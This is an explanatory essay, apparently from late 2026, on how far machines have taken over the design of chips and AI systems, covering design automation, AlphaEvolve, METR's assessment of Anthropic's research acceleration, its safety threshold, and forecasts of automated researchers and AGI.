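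Automation kept up partly because ch designs became more repetitive. A chip with eight identical processor cores has about eight times as many transistors as a chip with one, but takes far less than eight times as much work to design. Memory repeats the same small pattern millions of times. Companies could use the extra transistors for such repetition, though not always to much benefit. ITRS mentions a "Law of Observed Functionality" from consumer electronics, by which the number of transistors rises exponentially while the value to the user rises only linearly. It closely resembles "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which Vinge suggested for software.

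The difficulty did not disappear either. ITRS was still describing the gap in 2009 as a risk to the industry's investment.

### What did level off

The number of transistors did not level off in the early 2000s, but its growth has slowed. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two pieces of silicon in one package. Starting from the 20 million of 1995, that is a doubling about every 26 months, or every 28 if we count only one of the two pieces. At SIA's rate of 58 per cent a year, the number would have doubled every 18 months.

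Clock speed did stop rising, after decades of growth, at around 3 to 4 billion ticks a second in the mid-2000s, almost exactly when Vinge's condition called for a plateau. The cause was heat. Engineers had lowered the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, which kept the heat from each square millimetre roughly constant. They could not keep doing this, because transistors that switch at very low voltages also leak current when they are off. ITRS warned in 2003 that high-performance processors were on course to use far more power than their packages could handle. Manufacturers responded by putting several slower cores on each chip.

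Money also became a limit. By Spencer and Seitz's figures, Intel built its first factory in 1970 for less than $5 million, while a new one in 2000 would cost about $2 billion. Spencer expected the industry to stall in the first decade of the century for another reason, which was that companies had closed or shrunk the laboratories that had produced most of its inventions. (He ended by predicting that all his predictions were wrong.)

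So Vinge's condition was not met. Part of hardware performance levelled off around when he said it might, but mainly because of physics rather than an inability to automate design. This is evidence against the specific failure he described, but it does very little to support a singularity, because engineers kept the trend going with tools that had no general intelligence.

The plateau in clock speed also shows that slower progress in computers can hold back the design of new ones. Simulation programs had relied on faster processors to cope with larger chips. Foster found that when clock speeds stopped rising, simulation could no longer keep up with the largest designs, and companies turned to special hardware that imitates a chip before it is built.

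### Programs that search for designs

Chip-design tools fill in the details of something an engineer has specified. People gave some later programs building blocks and a way to score the results, and the programs searched for designs that nobody had specified.

Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, had a program design robots from plastic bars, motors and simple artificial neurons. The program began with 200 empty designs, made random changes, simulated the results and kept the ones that crawled furthest. After several hundred generations, a 3D printer made some of the winning designs, and people only had to snap in the motors. The real robots crawled, though some covered much less ground than in simulation because their limbs slipped. This was close to machine-led design from start to finish, but the robots could not design other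 robots, so each new run of the program started with the same abilities as the last.

Neural architecture search applied the same approach to AI. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network to propose the structure of another. Their system built and tested 12,800 candidates on 800 processors, and learned from each score what to propose next. On a standard test of image recognition, the best candidate misclassified 3.65 per cent of pictures, which was 0.09 percentage points fewer than the best comparable network designed by people, and it ran 5 per cent faster than that network.

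Much of the credit probably belongs to the people who chose the options, because they had already picked good ones. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that picking structures at random from a similar set of options worked about as well as a leading search method.

### Google's chip-placement system

In 2021, engineers still did much of the work of placing a chip's large blocks by hand, over weeks or months. That year, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google, described a neural network that places the blocks one at a time and receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. It trains on earlier chips before it starts on a new one. The researchers claimed that in under six hours the network produced layouts as good as or better than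 those of human experts, and that Google had used it for its own AI chips.

Other specialists doubted this. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues reconstructed the parts of the method that Google had not released and tested it on public designs. It often did worse than a commercial program and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and accepts fewer and fewer bad ones. In *The False Dawn* (2024), Igor Markov argued that the original paper had used weak comparisons and left out data that others needed to check it.

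Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng's team had not first trained the network on other chips, which was the method's central idea. They also said the team had used far less computing power and stopped training too early, and pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* reviewed the 2021 paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

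Google says it has used the system on three successive generations of its AI chips. The system placed 10 blocks in the first generation, with wires 3.2 per cent shorter than in the engineers' layouts, and 25 blocks in the third, with wires 6.2 per cent shorter. A company has little reason to keep using a tool that makes its chips worse, so the system probably works well inside Google. But outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on Google's private designs, and the public tests do not show that machine learning beats older methods when both get similar resources. The dispute concerns an improvement of at most a few per cent in one step of chip design.

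### AlphaEvolve

Unlike these systems, AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, clearly improved the process that had created it. An engineer gives it a program and a second program that scores the first. Google's Gemini language models generate changes, the scoring program tests them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. In *AlphaEvolve*, Alexander Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported several results that affect Google's own computing.

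| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power |
| How a matrix calculation used to train Gemini is divided up | 23% faster on average, which cuts Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Code for another calculation inside language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| A circuit in a future AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits |

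Gemini had helped make the training of later Gemini models cheaper, a small case of AI improving the production of AI. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said each round of feedback takes months. They also acknowledged that an ordinary synthesis tool had independently found the circuit improvement at a later stage.

Making the calculation 23 per cent faster cut training time by only 1 per cent because the calculation was a small part of training. A 23 per cent increase in speed shortens a calculation by about 19 per cent, so a 1 per cent overall saving implies that it took up about a twentieth of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent. If every new model cut training time by a further 1 per cent and nothing else changed, halving it would take 69 generations.

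Companies now want to automate more of chip design. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in October 2025 that the company's models had found ways to shrink parts of its first chip. He added that its engineers would have found the same improvements, but might have needed another month. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence to build AI that designs the chips AI runs on, and raised $300 million in January 2026. The funding does not show that the company can do this.

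### Why no runaway followed

In each of these cases, people set the goal and machines took over some of the steps towards it. The remaining steps then limited how fast the work could go. Verification took 55 per cent of the average chip project in 2016, so even if programs had done everything else instantly, projects would have been at most 1.8 times as fast. The factory would still have needed weeks to make each chip.

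One reading is that delegation to machines always follows the pattern seen in the chip industry. Computers helped to design faster computers for half a century, and this feedback loop produced steady exponential growth that eventually slowed. Each new tool removed one obstacle, and engineers ran into the next. On this view, AI systems that do research will continue the pattern, with large gains in particular tasks and modest ones overall.

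The other reading is that fifty years of steady growth is what partial automation should produce. The work left to people limits the speed of the whole process, and that limit disappears only when machines take over the last of that work. On this view, the growth so far provides almost no evidence about what happens when automation is complete.

The second reading is correct about the arithmetic, and the history of chips cannot refute it, because nobody has ever automated the last steps. But people who hold it often assume that those steps will shrink as automation advances, and in chip design they did not. The programs made complicated designs easier to produce, so companies produced more of them, and the number of people checking them more than doubled in nine years. Anyone who expects a break when the last step is automated therefore needs a reason to think that machines can also judge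 the results and that people will let them do so.

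## How far have machines taken over the design of AI by late 2026?

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the new code at Anthropic, and outside investigators thought the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. People still directed the research. Three measures of how much of the research machines have taken over give widely different figures.

Three measures of automation can give very different figures, as they might at a firm that designs and fits kitchens. A program draws 90 per cent of the lines on the firm's plans, which is the machine's share of the work. A designer using the program gets four times as much done in a week, which is labour uplift. But the firm finishes only a third more kitchens, because carpenters still need weeks to make the cupboards. This increase in output corresponds to overall acceleration, which for AI means how many times faster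 capabilities improve than they did before AI contributed.

### The share of the work

Anthropic reported in a June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (added to the main version of a project) in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single figures.

Engineers direct and review this code instead of typing it, so the percentage shows who typed the code but not who decided what it should do. It also shows little about how much faster the work goes. If Claude writes 80 of every 100 lines, an engineer without Claude might have written the same 100 lines slightly more slowly, or might have written only 20 in the same time.

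In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used a more demanding measure and reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Claude did this work from start to finish while people supervised.

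This is closer to machine-led design, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any bias in how Claude judges research could affect the result. Even if Claude leads a quarter of the work, it may not produce a quarter of the progress. If researchers hand over routine jobs first, Claude could lead a large share of the work but contribute little to the most important decisions.

OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities, so the definition describes machine-assisted design. Even on shorter tasks, of four to eight hours, people had to intervene in more than half of those the system completed successfully, Help Net Security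 reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

All these figures come from companies grading their own products. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test. It gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both pieces of research they produced. Repeating one of the two with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome.

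The agents could build whatever the research needed, but they did not produce work that specialists would accept. This failure is informative, although there were only two cases and researchers may be hard to please when a machine tackles their own question.

### How much more does each researcher get done?

Anthropic also reported that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

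Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how writing eight times as much code would affect research overall. He assumed a line of code is still worth as much as it was before 2025 and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output.

A simple model shows how a figure of that size can arise. Suppose code has a weight of one-third in producing research and everything else stays the same. Multiplying the code by eight then doubles the research, because the cube root of 8 is 2. With a weight of one-half, research rises 2.8 times. The assumption about quality is the doubtful part, since a program can turn out long-winded code at almost no cost. Kwa presented the conclusion as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. (Claude checked his mathematics, but no second person did.)

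A controlled trial would be better evidence. In August 2025 METR started its second trial of this kind, with 57 software developers. The developers described each task before METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. But the following February, METR (2026) reported that wider use of AI had made gains on individual tasks harder to measure. Such a trial needs people who will do some of their work without AI tools, and they are likely to become rarer and less typical as the tools improve.

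Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey when it argued, in its February 2026 risk report, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was small, the questions were badly framed and the possible answers were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the report had overlooked the important possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

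By October 2026, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered them with little effort and because a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company.

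### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure overall acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The company gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures for computing and staffing, records of efficiency gains, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR depends on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

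METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the test scores of successive Anthropic models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had given a lower figure, 1.7, in the system card, or technical document, that it published with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR attributed the difference to the newer models in its own data.

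The estimated speed-up also depends on when the faster period is assumed to have begun, as Anthropic had shown in April when it analysed the scores of Claude Mythos Preview. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times. If it changed with the next version, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than fourfold. The estimates after the change rest on so few models that one unusually good model can alter the result greatly.

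METR ran its analysis many times, with different statistical methods, tests and selections of models. Its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, though most were close to 2. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

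This conclusion rests on more than the test scores. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Even the people who saw everything were unsure what it meant, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

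Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would increase the danger by giving other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to test the most important claims.

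### How much of it is due to AI?

METR was confident that the faster progress did not come from faster growth in the computing used for training. Its best guess was that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, since 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. One published piece of evidence is Rodriguez's point that the acceleration seems to have started in October 2025, about when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. But METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, so the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, and AI may have kept it going after their effects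 should have faded.

The interviews suggest how AI might have done this. One researcher told METR that the company was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". When testing an idea takes a few minutes of a researcher's attention instead of several days, people can try ideas they would once have dismissed. The researchers still supply the ideas and decide which results to follow up.

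Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them, and METR found no highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. It saw signs, however, that such contributions would soon play a larger role. It found no serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

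### Doubts about the doubling

The philosopher Toby Ord has a different explanation for the test scores. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models did, and larger runs usually bring a single jump in ability. He argues that, allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's finding about training computing does not fully rule this out, because a company whose computing grows steadily may still put the extra into one very large run instead of spreading it over several models.

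Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part Anthropic had allowed it to publish. Rodriguez, who describes the exchange, adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders cannot see that evidence, so they cannot use it to check METR's conclusion.

Anthropic's earlier progress may also be a poor baseline. If its models improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, a return to normal progress would look like an acceleration. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models might have been less closely tuned to the tests than theirs. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the question with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result,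 but Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli ended up convinced of it.

The index may also exaggerate how much faster AI is improving in general, because most of the tasks behind it have answers that are easy to check, and progress may accelerate on such tasks first. METR acknowledged this, but it also found cases where tests understated the acceleration. For example, scores on mathematics tests had not accelerated much, although AI had begun to solve famous open problems.

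Anthropic also had a financial interest in the result. On 26 October it filed to go public, and it was listed on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report. Investors might well pay more for a company that appears to be pulling ahead. But METR reached its conclusion independently, and according to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the report at length, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration before the study. The redactions would worry me more if METR had said that the hidden evidence pointed to slower progress.

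### Anthropic's own threshold

The question of a doubling matters in practice for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety plans to what its models can do. Once the company reaches the policy's threshold for automated research, it plans to protect its models better against theft, record critical development work and use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems.

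Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that there are two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which would come close to machine-led design. The second is progress at twice the normal pace. For the second to count, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

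The policy compares the current pace of progress with the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over an extended period without much help from AI. This is a harder test than METR's, which used the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, so a company could double its average pace without meeting the policy's threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Anthropic's acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 times |
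| August | Private version of the same report | Just under 2 times, possibly more |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model probably does not meet the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Threshold met, based on expected future models |

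The two August versions differed more in tone than in substance. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one private indicator implied 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

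METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic had become less sure because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026). In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling.

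The filings show how hard it is to notice an acceleration in time. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify one until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. Test scores reveal a faster pace only after the research behind them is finished, which is a good reason for the policy to allow decisions based on expectations. But Zinner points out that Anthropic does not specify in the November filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The filing therefore does not independently confirm METR's figure.

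McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. On 12 November Zinner could find no separate announcement about the threshold. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that AI could not yet build its own successor, but might be able to "in the near future". He also announced that Anthropic would delay the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable.

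Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. If Anthropic keeps both promises, future measurements will also be harder to interpret, since a slower rise in test scores could reflect the company's restraint as well as the limits of AI.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

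In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra worked backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI has sped up researchers. She argued that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

Her calculation assumes that AI capabilities depend on software efficiency multiplied by training computing. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra growth. If software used to supply half of the growth, it must improve three times as fast to double the total, because it has to supply 1.5 times the old total instead of half of it. If software used to supply two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range was 2.5 to 3, which she widened to 2 to 3 because the size of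 the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

She then assumed that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally in improving software, and that each can partly make up for a shortage of the other (an elasticity of substitution of 1). With the same computing, doubling the research then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers therefore need an uplift of 4 to 9 to make software improve two to three times as fast.

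Finally, Cotra assumed that discoveries get harder to make. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so researchers need a growing uplift just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, she thought the necessary uplift might be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less. She compared an uplift of 10 to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

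The answer depends heavily on the first two assumptions. The table repeats her steps with different weights of labour and with METR's and Ord's estimates of the overall pace. It leaves out the final adjustment for harder discoveries and treats all of the acceleration as caused by AI.

| Weight of labour in software research | Uplift needed for 1.4 times the pace | Uplift needed for 2 times the pace |
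|---|---|---|
| One-third | 4 to 6 | 16 to 27 |
| One-half | 2.6 to 3.2 | 6 to 9 |
| Two-thirds | 2 to 2.4 | 4 to 5 |

If labour and computing were harder to substitute for each other, the calculation could have no solution. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, which is not enough to make software improve 2.5 times as fast. AI could not then cause a true doubling unless it also helped the company get more from its computers, for example by choosing better experiments.

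Cotra noted that her figure of 10 lines up surprisingly well with the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement is weak support for either number. Reasonable assumptions give anything from 2 to 27, so her calculation would have been compatible with almost any answer from the polls. It is also compatible with Kwa's estimate of more than 2, because that estimate covered only coding agents in the second quarter of the year. It is safer to conclude that labour uplift is well above overall acceleration, as it should be if researchers still have to wait for experiments.

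### Who is leading the design?

AI development as a whole is still machine-assisted design. Machines do most of the coding and a growing share of the experiments, but people generally choose the directions and judge the results. The researcher who sends Claude ten ideas is doing both, even if Claude does everything in between.

Some of the work probably counts as machine-led within narrow limits. In the quarter of research that Claude led in August, it may have chosen what to try, tried it and assessed the outcome before a supervisor looked at the result. Placement programs did the same for one step of chip design decades earlier, but Claude can do it for many kinds of task, and the whole process also seems to have sped up.

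If METR is right, AI progress began to speed up markedly while people still made the most important decisions. Good's explosion starts only when machines can design better machines than people can, so his argument does not require this earlier acceleration. A year of faster progress is too short to show a lasting jump. But the acceleration would mean that the pace of AI development could change a great deal before machines take over the design.

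## When do forecasters expect it now?

Most current forecasts give dates for events that might lead to the singularity, such as the arrival of AI that can replace human researchers, rather than for the singularity itself. Their central estimates range from 2027 to 2050.

### Five different events

The earliest of these events is an automated programmer. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as AI so useful that a company at the frontier would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project is a small research group that revises its forecasts every few months. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives his forecast as a median, the date by which he thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened.

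An automated researcher would have to do more than write code. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the same group's newest forecast, describes a "superhuman AI researcher" so capable that a company with one would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. OpenAI has a target date for an automated AI researcher, but a target is not a forecast. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had estimated the chance of an AI system that builds its successor with no human involvement.

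AI that matches people at all tasks is often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but nearly every forecaster defines it differently. Lifland and colleagues mean AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. It asked them about AI that does 90 per cent of non-physical work better than a professional in the top tenth, for at most five times what a person costs, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, has a question on the first general AI system,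 and its criteria include a robot assembling a model car.

Cotra's estimate of labour uplift at Anthropic recently led her to consider what would happen next, including superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, personally puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. Of the forecasters discussed here, only Kurzweil still gives a date for the singularity itself. In his 2024 book, he kept his forecasts of human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

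| Event | Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Method | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated programmer | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Model of AI progress | Not clearly stated |
| Automated researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 2027 | Several extrapolations and a model | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| | Clark | May 2026 | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Personal estimate | – |
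| | OpenAI | September 2026 | March 2028 | Company target | – |
| AI that matches people at all tasks | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | Several extrapolations and a model | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| | Kurzweil | 2024 | 2029 | Trend in computing | – |
| | Metaculus | July 2026 | October 2032 | Combined predictions | – |
| | AI Impacts | December 2024 | 2042 | Survey of researchers | No major disruption to science |
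| | Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 2050 | Panel of experts | It arrives before 2100 |
| Superintelligence | Cotra | November 2026 | Within a year | "Naive" extrapolation | The acceleration compounds |
| | Christiano | November 2026 | One chance in three within a year | Personal estimate | The current pace continues |
| Singularity | Kurzweil | 2024 | 2045 | Trend in computing | – |

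Some of these forecasts are compatible. An AI company might have an automated researcher in 2027, even if machines cannot do every human task better and more cheaply than people until 2042.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI will exist before 2100, which makes it earlier than a forecast without that condition. The panel's middle estimate was an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Someone who gave the middle answer to both questions would put half of that 80 per cent before 2050, which is only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by then.

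### What changed in November

METR's report of 5 November put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier within days. Eli Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given an even chance that one would arrive before 2029.

They and their colleagues had not expected anything like METR's result. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. So they tried several other ways to forecast the automated researcher.

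| Method | Forecast for a superhuman researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least convincing because it comes from the few model runs in which something very unlikely happened. The forecast moved later when the group also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May. Lifland and colleagues called their analysis of why the model had failed "highly preliminary".

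Agreement between the methods is not strong evidence either. In the AI Futures Project's August update, three forecasts of the automated programmer, based on coding speed, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, the group was trying to explain why its model had been wrong.

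The result of the simplest August calculation depends heavily on one uncertain number, the amount by which AI already speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI was making them twice as fast, and that the gain above their unaided speed was doubling every five months. He expected an automated programmer to correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. Starting from the fourfold speed-up in Anthropic's April staff survey shortens this to 13 months. Starting from the twelvefold speed-up in the October polls shortens it to four months, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

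Cotra's forecast of superintelligence within a year holds only if METR's estimate is about right, AI is causing most of the acceleration, and each improvement speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner. She called the extrapolation naive and, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), thought the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

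Christiano also relied on METR's result, along with the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is alarming, but it means he thinks it will probably take longer. *Quickly, There's No Time*, in the newsletter thezvi, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and expressed concern that some people were overreacting.

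These revisions came from a small group of people who know one another's work. Cotra and Christiano are married, as Mother Jones notes, and Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post. The forecasters also relied heavily on the same METR report, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence in it. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among several independent forecasts would be.

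The newest dates may also move again. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for AI that can match top experts was 2031. By that November it was 2035, after he and his colleagues corrected and rebuilt their model. A year later, every member of the group gave at least a 35 per cent chance of such AI before 2028.

### The wording of the question

Wording strongly affects the answers in the AI Impacts survey. Researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. For machines able to take over every occupation, the median was 2098. The two dates are 56 years apart, even though machines that could do every task better should also be able to do every job.

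*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a gap of more than 69 years in the previous edition of the survey, so the gap was not limited to one survey. Respondents to the question about jobs may have been thinking of customers who prefer human workers, or of how slowly employers change. The choice between these questions can affect the forecast more than the choice of experts.

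Some forecasts don't define what they predict, which makes them hard to mark as wrong. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" but did not explain what would count. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed. About a quarter thought AI that improves itself with little human help already existed.

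A single date also doesn't show how unsure a forecaster may be. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gave AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. His range is almost as wide as the range between different forecasters' medians. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of an early date. He and his colleagues described 2027 as the most likely year at the time of publication, but their medians were somewhat later.

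### Does the speed-up compound?

Suppose someone at the end of 2026 expects AGI in 2050, 24 years away, if progress continues at the old pace. If all of AI now advances twice as fast and stays at that pace, the same progress takes 12 years and AGI arrives in 2038. At 1.4 times the old pace, METR's estimate for all developers together, it takes about 17 years.

But suppose the pace keeps doubling, so that AI makes two years of progress at the old pace in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third. That adds up to 14 years of progress, and the remaining ten take about seven months. AGI then arrives in 2030. Two people can therefore agree on how much progress AGI still requires and how fast AI is improving today, but still give dates eight years apart.

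Forecasters who expect compounding assume that the returns to research are high enough and that no bottleneck intervenes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the AI used inside OpenAI and Google falls far short of the abilities assumed in forecasts with short timelines. He looked at the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time in real work. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or the trend in METR's test results would predict.

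Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's report was about Anthropic alone. The two sides may disagree partly because they looked at different companies, or because AI improves faster on tests with clear answers than on messy work.

### Who answered, and when

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released its first coding agent. The Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey in May 2026, six months before METR's report, so neither survey can show what its respondents think now.

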